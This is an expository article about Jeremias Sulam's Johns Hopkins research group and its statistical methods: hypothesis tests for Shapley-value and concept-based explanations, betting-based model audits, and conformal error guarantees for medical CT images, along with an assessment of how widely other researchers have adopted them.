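# Jeremias Sulam's research group at Johns Hopkins and the spread of its methods

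## The group, its members and the Mathematical Institute for Data Science

Jeremias Sulam leads a machine-learning research group in the biomedical engineering department of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. The group studies deep learning models, the large neural networks now used to help read medical scans and sort images. It investigates which parts of the input a model's output depends on, how large the error in that output could be, and whether a small change to the input would alter it. Many methods address these questions, but Sulam and his students look for answers that come with a proof. Such a proof might show that a certain kind of mistake will happen no more often than a limit the user sets, or that no change to the input below a certain size can affect the output.

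### From sparse models to Johns Hopkins

Sulam studied bioengineering at the Universidad Nacional de Entre Ríos in Argentina and began a doctorate in computer science under Michael Elad at the Technion in Israel in 2013. Sulam finished the thesis, *From Local to Global Sparse Modeling*, in 2018 (Sulam, 2026, *Curriculum Vitae*).

A sparse model describes a signal as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection, called a dictionary. It is written x ≈ Dγ, where x is the signal (for instance, a small patch of an image), the columns of D are the candidate patterns, and γ is a list of weights, nearly all of them zero. A patch of 64 pixels might need only four patterns out of 256. Sparse models appeal to theorists because they can often prove results about problems with so few active parts. They can state conditions on how alike the patterns are, how many are active and how much noise there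 is that guarantee an algorithm will find the right weights, or weights close to them.

With Elad, Vardan Papyan and Yaniv Romano, Sulam stacked sparse models in layers and used the result as a theory of convolutional neural networks, the standard networks for images. In a closely related 2020 paper, Sulam, his student Ramchandran Muthukumar and a colleague studied how well classifiers that use sparse models withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Sulam's medical work also began during his doctorate. In the summer of 2016, he worked on deep learning for breast cancer classification at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa.

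Johns Hopkins hired Sulam as an assistant professor in October 2018 and promoted him to associate professor in January 2026. He holds secondary appointments in computer science and in applied mathematics and statistics. By his own count, the group has received more than $4.4 million in funding since 2018. The larger grants match its research topics fairly closely. The US National Science Foundation is paying about $573,000 over five years for work on interpretable and robust models, and the National Institutes of Health awarded about $889,000 for a project on demographic bias in radiology models. Canon Medical Systems, which makes scanners, put $368,000 into a project on removing noise from computed tomography (CT) images, and Sulam's share was half of that amount.

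### MINDS

The Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS) is part of Johns Hopkins's Whiting School of Engineering. In August 2022 it had more than 40 tenure-line and research faculty, along with their graduate students, and was one of the school's 25 interdisciplinary centres and institutes, according to Johns Hopkins University's job notice *Director, Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS)* (2022). It brought together mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and engineers to work out the principles behind the analysis of very large, high-dimensional data, and it ran workshops and summer schools. The university wanted the new director to keep MINDS as the "disciplinary and intellectual foundation of AI research" on campus. The notice was meant to attract candidates and may flatter the institute, but its description of the field fits Sulam's work well.

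Sulam describes himself as a core member of MINDS. From 2018 to 2022 he organised the seminar series that the institute shares with the university's Center for Imaging Science. He chaired the MINDS awards committee from 2019 to 2022 and sat on its search committee for two faculty searches between 2020 and 2022. Among his students, Bharti received the institute's data science fellowship for the spring and summer of 2022, and Teneggi held its summer fellowship in 2024. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024), which introduced one of the group's best-known tests, lists MINDS as the first affiliation for both men, ahead of their departments.

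The group has real ties to MINDS, which seems most fairly described as the mathematical community in which the group works. The institute does not employ the group as a department would. The students take their degrees in computer science or biomedical engineering, and Sulam lists no MINDS grant among his research funding.

### Students and collaborators

Five doctoral students carried most of the work on explanations, uncertainty and robustness. The table follows Sulam's list of February 2026.

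| Student | Research subject | Doctoral years | Co-adviser | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambar Pal | Robustness to altered inputs, from the geometry of data | 2018–2024 | René Vidal | Amazon |
| Ramchandran Muthukumar | Robust and sparse models | 2019–2025 | None listed | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Chicago |
| Beepul Bharti | Fairness and interpretability | 2021– | None listed | Doctoral student, February 2026 |
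| Zhenghan Fang | Image reconstruction, mainly for brain imaging | 2021– | None listed | Doctoral student, February 2026 |
| Jacopo Teneggi | Interpretability and uncertainty | 2022– | None listed | Doctoral student, February 2026 |

Pal defended his thesis in July 2024 and Muthukumar in July 2025. Muthukumar, whose interests are machine learning and high-dimensional statistics for science, joined the University of Chicago Data Science Institute in September 2025. Teneggi first joined the group as a master's student in 2020, so he has been with Sulam longer than the table indicates.

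By the students' own accounts, Fang works on inverse problems, which involve recovering an image from indirect and noisy measurements, and on magnetic resonance imaging of nerve fibres in the brain. Bharti is interested in how to use algorithms responsibly in high-stakes settings such as governance and healthcare, and he spent the summer of 2024 at the biotechnology company Genentech. Teneggi has interned at three companies or research organisations, including the protein-design company Profluent, where he worked in 2023 on uncertainty estimates for generated sequences. Jeff Ruffolo, another former student of Sulam's, now works at Profluent.

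A few outside collaborators appear repeatedly on the group's papers. Vidal, at the University of Pennsylvania, works with the group on robustness. Romano, a co-author since the Technion years, helped devise one of the tests for explanations. J. Webster Stayman has worked with the group on uncertainty in CT images, Paul Yi on bias in radiology models, and Sam Buchanan on learned models of what images look like.

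### Null hypotheses, p-values and significance levels

In their 2024 paper, Teneggi and Sulam write that people who explain a model's predictions need "precise statistical guarantees", including control of the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. Both ideas are based on standard hypothesis testing.

A hospital worries that its cancer-detection model gives higher scores to scans from machine A than to scans from machine B. It scans ten patients on both machines and notes which of each patient's scans scored higher. The null hypothesis, the default claim that the test is meant to reject, is that the choice of machine has no effect on the score. If that is true, and ignoring ties, each patient's two scans are equally likely to score higher, like the two sides of a fair coin. Suppose machine A's scan scores higher for nine of the ten patients.

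The p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital computes from these data. Here it is the chance, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided towards A as the one that occurred. Ten coin tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of those give A nine wins and one gives it all ten, so p = 11/1,024, or about 0.011. The significance level, α, is the threshold the hospital fixed before looking at the data, often 0.05. Since 0.011 is below 0.05, the hospital rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the machine matters. If A had won only eight times, there would be 45 more outcomes to count, so p would be 56/1,024, or about 0.055, and the hospital could not reject the null hypothesis. That would mean ten patients were too few to settle the matter, not that the machines are equivalent.

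A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. A hospital that sticks to α = 0.05 will therefore blame a harmless machine at most 5% of the time, which is what it means to control the false positive rate. A p-value of 0.011 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.1% chance of being true. It also does not measure the size of the effect, because with many thousands of patients even a trivial gap between the machines would produce a tiny p-value.

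The false discovery rate matters when someone runs many tests at once. An analyst who tests 100 features that have no effect, each at α = 0.05, can expect up to five false alarms. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. In the group's tests for explanations, a feature of the input or a nameable property of an image takes the place of the scanner.

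### Lectures and public statements

In 2025, Sulam made the case for testing to a wide audience in a tutorial at two of the main computer vision conferences, CVPR in June and ICCV in October. He taught it with Vidal and with Aditya Chattopadhyay of Amazon Web Services. The June slides, *Foundations of Interpretable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal, 2025), show some disagreement. Chattopadhyay opened with post-hoc methods, which try to explain a model after it has been trained. Their basic difficulty, he pointed out, is that nobody knows the true explanation, which one would need in order to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Vidal called post-hoc explanations unreliable, and his answer was to build models that are interpretable by design.

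Sulam stayed with post-hoc methods and tried to determine which claims they can support. He focused on the Shapley value, which is a feature's contribution to a prediction, averaged over the sets of other features to which it could be added. He concluded that Shapley values are among the most popular explanation methods of their kind, but that they need care because the result depends on how one fills in the features that are left out. He also concluded that they can be used to test specific statistical claims, although Lloyd Shapley devised them for a different purpose in game theory.

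The second conclusion is the most practical, and Sulam illustrated it with a model that predicts mortality from five measurements in a US health survey but ignores one of them, body mass index. If one fills in the missing features without regard to how they occur together in real people, body mass index gets a Shapley value of zero, which is "true to the model". If one fills them in as they actually occur together, body mass index can get a nonzero value because it tends to rise and fall with waist size, and the result is "true to the data". Someone auditing a lender's model would presumably want the first method, while the second suits someone looking for patterns in the population. Neither is wrong, but a reader who isn't told which one was used could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

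Sulam also taught the group's own methods in that lecture, including two of its tests. In *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Vidal and Sulam announced that the October session would cover explaining deep networks with "Shapley values and statistical testing".

His invited talks over the same period were on similar topics. In February 2025 he spoke on testing and betting at the online Theory of Interpretable AI seminar. His abstract, in the programme *tiai seminar*, begins with the growing demand for interpretable models in high-stakes domains. He spoke in Amazon Web Services' seminar series on responsible AI in June, and at a statistics workshop at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia in December. On 26 February 2026 he presented the betting test at EnCORE (2026), a workshop on interpretability at the University of California San Diego. Its organisers, Lily Weng and Sanjoy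 Dasgupta, wanted to discuss how interpretability supports reliability, safety and human oversight. He also had a seminar scheduled for March in the mathematics department of the University of Pittsburgh.

Johns Hopkins' computer science department has also presented the group's work to general readers, in "Putting trust to the test" (October 2023) and "Wanna bet?" (December 2024). In his lectures and papers, Sulam defines trust fairly narrowly, as whether a particular claim about a model holds and with what chance of error. Teneggi describes the aim more warmly as "building AI systems we can actually trust", especially where people's health is at stake.

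### Independent uptake

This activity publicizes the methods, but it cannot show whether anyone outside the group has found them worth using. A stricter measure is independent uptake, which means the use, extension or criticism of a method in work whose authors include no current or former group members and no co-authors of that method. Passing citations are excluded, but criticism counts because a critic has to engage with how the method works.

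Under this definition, a method does not spread when the people who developed it use it elsewhere, as when Pal applies his doctoral results at Amazon or Stayman uses the CT method in his own laboratory. The tutorials count only if someone who attended them or read the slides publishes work using the methods. Canon's grant shows that a manufacturer was interested in the research, but not that it put the research into a scanner.

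The test applies to each method separately, which leaves a grey area. Romano co-wrote one of the explanation tests, so a sequel from him would not count. He did not co-write the group's methods for CT images, so his using those without anyone from the group would count, though one might reasonably give it less weight than the same work by a stranger. Invitations also vary in how well they show outside interest. Amazon Web Services, where the seminar took place, employs both a former student and a tutorial partner. The San Diego invitation is better evidence because neither organiser is among Sulam's listed co-authors, but it is an invitation to talk about the method, not a use of it.

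## Testing which features and concepts a prediction depends on

Software can easily compute a Shapley value for every feature of a model's input. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) investigated what a large value means. They imagined a clinician using a diagnostic model, with Shapley values of 0.30 for the patient's age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. If the clinician reports only weight, which has the largest value, the report may omit something important. Reporting every feature with a positive value would mean listing all four, which would not help either. Shapley values come with no cut-off for deciding which features to report, and no error rate for any cut-off the clinician might choose.

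### From Shapley values to a test

Take a model f that turns n features of a patient into a risk score between 0 and 1. Choose one feature j, such as age, and a set C of other features, such as blood pressure and weight. Hold the features in C at the patient's own values, fill in all the others with random values typical of people who share the known ones, and average the resulting scores. Then do the same with j held fixed as well. The difference between the two averages is j's contribution to C, written γ. The Shapley value φ is a weighted average of these contributions over every possible C:

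φ(j) = Σ w(C) · γ(j, C), where w(C) = 1 / (n × the number of possible sets of the same size as C)

With four features, there are eight possible sets C for each j. The empty set and the set of all three other features each get a weight of 1/4, and the remaining six get 1/12 each.

Shapley values compare averages. The SHAP-XRT test compares whole distributions, one set C at a time. Its null hypothesis is that, once the features in C are known, fixing j at the patient's value leaves the distribution of the model's score unchanged. In its simplest form the test has three steps:

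1. Hold C and j at the patient's values, draw the other features at random, and record the model's score t.
2. Hold only C at the patient's values, draw everything else at random, including j, and record the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Count how many of the K scores are at least as high as t, add one, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

If K is 99 and three of the scores reach t, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. When the null hypothesis is true, t is another draw from the same distribution as the other 99 scores, so it is no more likely than any of them to rank near the top. The p-value is therefore valid regardless of the model's internal structure.

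The recipe adapts the conditional randomization test of Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, which checks whether a feature is linked to a real outcome across a population. Teneggi and colleagues apply it to a fixed model and a single patient, so a rejection concerns the model's score, not the disease. A rejection also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The random values follow the patterns in the data, so the test can reject for a feature that the model ignores, such as body mass index in Sulam's lecture example.

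### What a large Shapley value guarantees

With many null draws, the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ. As K grows, the expected p-value approaches the probability that the score with j fixed is no higher than the score without j fixed. If D is the first score minus the second, this is the probability that D is at most 0, or equivalently that 1 − D is at least 1. Since D is never more than 1, 1 − D is never negative, and its mean is 1 − γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that 1 − D is at least 1 is therefore at most 1 − γ.

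Teneggi and colleagues then combine all the tests for feature j into one. The combined null hypothesis is that j makes no difference for any C, so it is false if j matters for even one C. The combined p-value is twice the average of the individual p-values, because the average alone is not a valid p-value. Its expected value is at most 2(1 − φ), where φ is the Shapley value of j.

For the clinician's patient, the bound is 1.3 for weight, 1.4 for age, 1.6 for height and 1.7 for blood pressure. All four are above 1, so they are uninformative. The bound becomes informative only when a Shapley value exceeds 0.5, and it guarantees an expected p-value of at most 0.05 only when the Shapley value reaches 0.975. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over repeated runs, and the p-value from a single run could be higher.

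Few features will ever reach a Shapley value of 0.975, because a patient's Shapley values add up to the gap between the model's score for that patient and its average score, which is at most 1. The four values in the example already sum to 1, and none is close to 0.975. These features can still be important, but the clinician has to run the tests to find out whether they are significant, because the Shapley values alone don't show it.

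Each test needs samples from the conditional distribution of the data, meaning realistic values for the missing features given the known ones. Sampling them may be manageable for four clinical measurements, but it is a hard modelling problem for the pixels of a scan, and the validity proof assumes that this problem has been solved. The number of tests per feature also doubles with each added feature, reaching 524,288 with 20 features.

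The test is also one-sided, so it detects only features that raise the score. Teneggi and colleagues prove that when a feature's contribution γ is negative, the expected p-value is at least γ². If fixing feature j lowers the score by 0.9 on average, the expected p-value is at least 0.81, and the test will almost never reject. They comment at one point that a feature with a large negative Shapley value "does not contribute" to the distribution of the model's response. A failure to reject doesn't establish that, and a feature that lowers the score by 0.9 plainly matters. Earlier in the paper, they suggest detecting such features by running the test on 1 − f, which turns a drop in the score into a rise.

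### Crosses and blood smears

In the first of the paper's three experiments, the group used a known formula with six inputs and 1,000 samples, and plotted the p-values against both bounds. In the second, it used artificial images, each a two-by-two grid of patches, and labeled an image positive if any patch contained a cross. The group trained two small networks on these images and estimated how often the Shapley contributions alone would detect a cross at the 0.05 level, for different amounts of training data and noise.

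The third experiment used 1,425 microscope images of blood, some containing trophozoites, a stage of the malaria parasite. A standard image network learned to detect them with more than 99% accuracy on validation images. The group treated each quarter of an image as one feature, so each quarter had only eight contributions to compute. In one image, only one quarter contained an infected cell. That quarter's Shapley value was about 1, and all eight of its p-values were close to zero.

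In another image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each got a Shapley value of about 0.5 because adding either one changes the model's answer only if the other is not already visible. Of the eight possible sets of the remaining quarters, four leave out the other infected quarter, and their weights (1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12) add up to 1/2. The tests for those four sets rejected their null hypotheses. However, the bound on the p-value for the combined test is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, so the Shapley value alone is not enough to reject the combined null hypothesis, even though it is clearly false. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of Shapley values as test statistics and suggest looking for better ways to combine the p-values.

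In this experiment they filled the hidden quarters with the average training image instead of sampling realistic replacements. Many Shapley tools do the same, but this leaves no random draws to compare. The example is therefore a better illustration of how contributions relate to tests than of the error guarantee.

The idea of using quarters came from h-Shap, an earlier method by Teneggi, Alexandre Luster and Sulam. It computes Shapley values for the quarters of an image and then subdivides the ones that matter, because a calculation over every pixel would be infeasible. Teneggi, Sulam and the radiologist Paul Yi also studied the detection of bleeding in head CT. They found that weak supervision, which uses one label per examination instead of one per image, greatly reduces the number of labels required. That study is also relevant to the problem of missing features, because some networks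 accept a set of images of any size, so an analyst can leave images out without inventing replacements.

### Betting on concepts

A radiologist would probably rather hear that a model responded to the spiky edge of a nodule than see a map of influential pixels. In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, the conference version of *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam replaced pixels with semantic concepts, which are properties that people can name. Their method uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and phrases into lists of numbers in a shared space. Comparing an image's numbers with those for "striped wing" gives the amount of that concept in the image, on a scale from −1 to 1. Users can choose any concepts, typically about 20.

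The paper defines three null hypotheses for a concept and a class such as "dog":

- **Global:** across a population of images, the model's score for the class is independent of the amount of the concept.
- **Global conditional:** the score is independent of the concept once the amounts of all the other concepts are known. "Stick" may be linked to "dog" overall, yet add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
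- **Local:** for one particular image, fixing the concept at its observed amount does not change the distribution of the score, given some of the other concepts. This is the SHAP-XRT null hypothesis with concepts in place of input features.

Teneggi and Sulam prove that a classifier's score can depend on a concept even when the direction of the classifier's weights has zero overlap with the concept's direction. Comparing the two directions therefore can't replace testing.

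Their tests use betting. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and in each round stakes part of it against the null hypothesis. Each round multiplies the wealth K by 1 + vκ, where v is the share staked, κ is the payoff, and both v and κ are between −1 and 1. To set the payoff in the conditional test, the algorithm compares a real observation with a copy in which it has redrawn the concept's value based on the other concepts. If the null hypothesis is true, the two are statistically indistinguishable, so the game is fair and no strategy increases wealth on average. If it is false, the algorithm can learn from past rounds to tell them apart and bet accordingly.

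The test rejects once wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, so checking after every round does not inflate the false positive rate. If wealth grew by a steady 25% a round, it would go from about 18.2 after round 13 to 22.7 after round 14, when the test would reject. At 10% a round, the test would reject in round 32. Real wealth also falls in some rounds, but faster growth still tends to bring earlier rejection. The method therefore ranks concepts as more important the sooner their tests reject, a ranking that a p-value does not provide.

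Teneggi and Sulam prove that each test controls false positives, and they use a further correction to control the false discovery rate when testing many concepts. They have no guarantee for the rejection times, so the ranking, which is based on those times, has no guarantee either.

### Results on animals, birds and everyday objects

The experiments covered eight vision-language models and three image collections: Animals with Attributes 2, CUB (bird photographs), and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The main comparison was with the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which trains a linear classifier on the concepts and uses the classifier's weights to measure each concept's importance. Agreement in the table measures how similarly a method ranked concepts across the eight models. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the concepts a method selected matched human annotations.

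| Images | Method | Agreement across models | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Global betting test | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Animals | Global conditional betting test | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Animals | PCBM | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Imagenette | Global betting test | 0.51 | No annotations |
| Imagenette | Global conditional betting test | 0.54 | No annotations |
| Imagenette | PCBM | 0.45 | No annotations |
| Birds | Local betting test | 0.82 | 0.93 |

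The local test also ran on Imagenette, where the paper gives its agreement as 0.59 in one place and 0.71 in another. None of the other methods was comparable, because they describe a whole class rather than a single image. For one photograph of an English springer spaniel in water, "fishing" mattered to the prediction, although it might not matter for the breed in general. The betting tests also explain the original classifier, which was 99.5% accurate on the animals, while PCBM explains a substitute that was 95.1% accurate.

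These numbers are encouraging but don't show that the tests are faithful to the models. Human annotations record what an animal looks like, and a model may classify it correctly while ignoring half of those properties. A faithful test would then disagree with the annotators and score lower. Agreement between models has a similar problem, because different models may depend on different concepts. The bird result is also close to a best case, since the experiment took the presence of each concept from human annotations instead of estimating it.

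On the animal images, most concepts passed the significance threshold, so Teneggi and Sulam counted the ten highest-ranked concepts as important when they computed the F1 score. The ranking therefore did more to narrow the list than the yes-or-no answers, which are the guaranteed part of the method. Teneggi and Sulam also acknowledge that the conditional tests still need a way to sample realistic concept values or image representations, and that the model may poorly represent a concept that a user cares about.

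### Later work in the group

The image with two infected quarters also shows why one importance score may not be enough. Either quarter alone is sufficient for a positive result, but neither is necessary, because the other would produce the same result. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) formally define both ideas in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. A sufficient set of features preserves the model's output when all other features are missing, and removing a necessary set leaves the output uninformative. They connect sufficiency and necessity to conditional independence and Shapley values, and search for explanations that trade one off against the other. In their experiments, this approach found important features that a search for sufficiency or necessity alone could miss.

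Bharti and researchers at Genentech applied the idea to biology in *Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* (Bharti, Scalia and colleagues, 2025). They studied networks that predict where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA. Binding depends mainly on motifs, which are short unbroken stretches of sequence, but most explanation methods score each DNA letter separately and produce noisy results. Their Motif Explainer Models search for whole motifs that are sufficient or necessary for the prediction. Knowing which motifs can replace one another, and which must occur together, could reveal some of the rules by which cells control their genes.

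In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) use betting to monitor a model after release rather than to explain it. They consider a hospital that uses one model for many kinds of image and wants an alarm as soon as the model's average error differs from zero on any of them. Each kind of image supplies a stream of data with its own bettor. The usual approach, a Bonferroni correction, raises the threshold for an alarm to account for the number of streams. With k streams, one bettor's wealth must reach k/α, which is 1,000 for ten streams and α = 0.01.

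That approach wastes evidence when many streams have each gone slightly wrong. Suppose all ten bettors have doubled their money. The largest wealth is only 2, but the product of all ten is 1,024. The product does badly when one bettor has 2,000 and the other nine have 0.5 each. It is then about 4, while the average is about 200. The balanced test of Bharti and colleagues takes the mean of the product and the average, and rejects when it reaches 1/α, here 100. This mean is 513 in the first case and 102 in the second, so the test rejects in both. Multiplying wealth is safe when the streams are independent.

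In theory, too, the balanced test's expected waiting time grows like ln(k/α) when only one stream is at fault, as with Bonferroni. When all k streams are at fault, the part of the bound on the waiting time that depends on α shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but another part does not shrink.

In simulations with 250 streams, the balanced test typically rejected within 50 steps when 75% of the streams were faulty, well before Bonferroni did. When only a few were faulty, it was nearly as fast as Bonferroni, while the product alone had not rejected after 1,000 steps. When 30% were faulty, all the methods took about equally long.

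Bharti and colleagues also audited ConceptCLIP, a medical image model, on ten combinations of scan type and body region. Its average error was at least 0.05 in eight of them, and the product and balanced tests detected this fastest. After the group corrected every combination except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind. The null hypothesis is an average error of exactly zero, so a long enough audit will flag even a trivial error, and a hospital would still need to decide how much error it can tolerate.

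### Uptake by other researchers

Bharti is an author of each of these follow-up papers, so none is evidence of independent adoption. There is little evidence of adoption outside the group. One apparent example is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis seemed to show a dead fish responding to photographs. It argues that researchers should test explanations of neural networks against explicit null hypotheses and report their uncertainty. In one of its experiments, simple classifiers could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT better than chance, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

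*Dead Salmons* is parallel work that cites none of the group's papers and names a 2024 study of circuits in language models by Claudia Shi and colleagues as the closest precedent. It also uses a different null hypothesis, randomizing the network, whereas SHAP-XRT keeps the network and randomizes the input. SHAP-XRT could correctly find that a feature affects the score of a network with random weights, because such a network still responds to its input even though it has learned nothing.

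Three papers from 2026 come closer to the original question about Shapley values, but their statistical tools come from outside the group. *MinShap* tests a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average one, with p-values that build on work by Brian Williamson and colleagues. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* proposes two tests of whether a gene's Shapley values help to explain patients' outcomes, one using regression and the other a general method by Torsten Hothorn and colleagues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* fills in missing features conditionally, as SHAP-XRT does, but bases its estimator on copulas, which describe how variables depend on one another. Other statisticians evidently find the question worth asking, but it is much less clear whether they have found the group's answer useful. A laboratory could be using the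 group's tests in an applied paper that is easy to overlook.

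## Error guarantees for medical scans and patient groups

In *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model*, Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how far a medical image cleaned up by a generative model could be from the truth. They started from a case like that of a radiologist who sees a small bright spot, which could be a calcification, in a cleaned-up CT scan of a patient's abdomen. The spot may be real, or the model may have added it based on what it learned from other patients' scans about how an abdomen usually looks.

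Sulam's group studied diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small random steps. Two runs on the same noisy scan give slightly different images, so many runs give a range of values for each pixel. With 128 runs, the range from the 12th-lowest to the 117th-lowest value will contain the pixel's value in the next run at least 80% of the time. These ranges measure only how consistent the runs are, so if every run adds the same calcification that isn't in the patient, the ranges there will be narrow but miss the true pixel values.

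### How conformal risk control works

Comparing the ranges with the truth takes a calibration set, which consists of noisy scans held out from training for which a clean version also exists. Conformal risk control uses this set to decide how much to widen the intervals:

1. The user chooses an error limit ε, the share of pixels that may fall outside their intervals, and a failure probability δ.
2. The algorithm widens every interval by λ on each side and measures the average share of true pixel values that still fall outside.
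3. It adds a safety margin, because the calibration scans may happen to be easy ones.
4. It starts with a large λ and shrinks it for as long as the measured error plus the margin stays below ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this calibration produces intervals that miss at most a share ε of the pixels, on average over future scans. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) for n calibration images. With 200 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.076, so ε = 0.10 requires a measured error below about 0.024. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

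Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for strict limits. In the group's CT experiment, the limit was 0.05 and at most 384 images were available for this final step. With 384 images, the inequality gives a margin of about 0.055, so even a measured error of zero would have failed. The experiment must therefore have used one of the tighter inequalities the paper mentions.

### One widening for each group of pixels

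Stephen Bates and colleagues developed the original procedure, risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS), which uses the same λ for every pixel. When only some pixels are hard to reconstruct, this makes the intervals for the others wider than necessary. Widening every pixel's interval by 0.1 on each side adds 0.20 to the mean interval length. If only a fifth of the pixels need it, widening just their intervals adds 0.04.

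The version by Teneggi and colleagues, K-RCPS, sorts pixels into K groups according to how large their errors tend to be, and gives each group its own λ. It sets aside part of the calibration data to solve this problem:

minimise Σ nₖλₖ, subject to an average penalty of at most ε

Here nₖ is the number of pixels in group k. The penalty replaces the count of misses, which is hard to optimise because each pixel switches abruptly from inside its interval to outside it. The penalty is zero near the middle of an interval, reaches 1 at the edge and keeps rising beyond it. Since it is never smaller than the count of misses, a limit on the penalty also limits the misses. It is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. Doing so takes less than a second when the algorithm works with a sample of 50 or 100 pixels.

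This solution has no safety margin yet. For the final calibration, K-RCPS uses the remaining images. It adds the same amount to every group's λ, then lowers that amount as far as the error limit allows. Because this step chooses only one number, the original procedure's guarantee still holds.

The group had to correct its theorem because the conference version allowed a search over every possible combination of widenings, while the safety margin is valid only for a combination fixed in advance. A free search could find a combination that passes by luck. The corrected theorem restricts the search to a single line chosen beforehand. The algorithm already searched this way, so the results still hold.

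### Faces and abdomens

Teneggi and colleagues tested K-RCPS on celebrity faces and abdominal CT scans, adding the noise themselves. They set δ to 0.10 for both datasets and ε to 0.10 for faces and 0.05 for CT. They repeated the calibration 20 times. One comparison method, Conffusion by Eliahu Horwitz and Yedid Hoshen, retrains the diffusion model to output intervals directly. Every method in the table met its error limit, so shorter intervals are better.

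| Starting intervals | Calibration | Mean length, faces | Mean length, CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, calibrated ranges | RCPS | 0.276 | 0.151 |
| Repeated runs, calibrated ranges | K-RCPS | 0.264 | 0.137 |
| Conffusion, additive version | RCPS | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Conffusion, additive version | K-RCPS | 0.313 | 0.114 |
| Conffusion, multiplicative version | RCPS | 0.695 | 0.113 |
| Quantile regression | RCPS | 0.484 | 0.294 |

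With calibrated ranges, K-RCPS shortened the intervals modestly, by about 4% for faces and 9% for CT. The reported figures are the best from a search over 12 combinations of settings, so they slightly overstate the advantage of K-RCPS. Conffusion had the shortest CT intervals, but they apply to the retrained model and provide no guarantee about the original model's images.

The CT images covered a range of 400 Hounsfield units, the units in which CT measures density, so a mean interval length of 0.137 is about 55 units. The liver and spleen usually differ by less than that on a scan without contrast agent. However, the noise in the paper's CT examples was extreme, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and less noise should give narrower intervals.

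### Intervals that follow the organs

Fixed pixel groups suit faces because a program can line up the eyes and mouths, but in CT the same pixel may show liver in one patient and stomach in another. *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography* (Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam, 2025) therefore defines the groups by anatomy. Its method, sem-CRC, runs a segmentation model called SuPrem on the cleaned-up scan to find nine structures, including the liver, pancreas and each kidney. It then sets a separate λ for each structure, for the rest of the body and for the background.

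This method has a weaker guarantee than K-RCPS, with no δ. It keeps the expected error at or below ε, averaged over both the calibration scans and future scans, so a hospital that calibrates once has no stated probability that its own intervals will stay within that limit. In return, the measured error can almost reach the limit. With 200 calibration images and a limit of 0.10, it can be as high as 0.0955, compared with 0.024 under Hoeffding's inequality.

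The group trained networks on 5,195 scans and tested them on two other public collections, TotalSegmentator (1,429 scans) and FLARE23 (1,000 scans). The networks removed artificial noise in one task and reconstructed scans from simulated low-dose measurements in the other. Each calibration used 512 scans, with 128 more for testing. The table gives mean interval lengths as a percentage of the intensity range, for ε = 0.10.

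| Method | Denoising, TotalSegmentator | Denoising, FLARE23 | Reconstruction, TotalSegmentator | Reconstruction, FLARE23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One λ for all pixels | 11.60 | 9.16 | 10.43 | 6.19 |
| Fixed pixel groups | 9.37 | 6.81 | 9.32 | 6.20 |
| sem-CRC, limit on the whole image | 8.72 | 6.36 | 8.95 | 6.18 |
| sem-CRC, limit on every structure | 11.84 | 8.06 | 12.43 | 7.72 |

For denoising on TotalSegmentator, sem-CRC shortened the intervals by a quarter compared with a single λ. Most of that gain came from using groups at all, and having the groups follow the organs added about 7% to it. On FLARE23 reconstruction, the three methods with a whole-image limit were practically tied.

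The last row is probably the most relevant to a doctor. When the limit applies to the whole image, low error in the background can offset high error in the organs. If half the pixels are background and their intervals never miss, the intervals for the other half can miss 20% of the time and the image still meets a 10% limit. Teneggi and colleagues found this pattern in their reconstruction experiments, where every method with a whole-image limit produced intervals that were too cautious on the background and missed too often on organs. Limiting the error separately for each structure fixes this but makes the intervals wider.

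### What an average can hide

Even a separate error limit for each organ does not guarantee accuracy within a lesion. At a resolution of 1.5 mm, a round lesion 10 mm across covers about 35 of the 65,536 pixels in a slice. A 10% limit allows more than 6,500 pixels to fall outside their intervals, so every pixel of the lesion could do so and the error would barely change. A radiologist therefore cannot use the guarantee to determine whether the bright spot is a real calcification.

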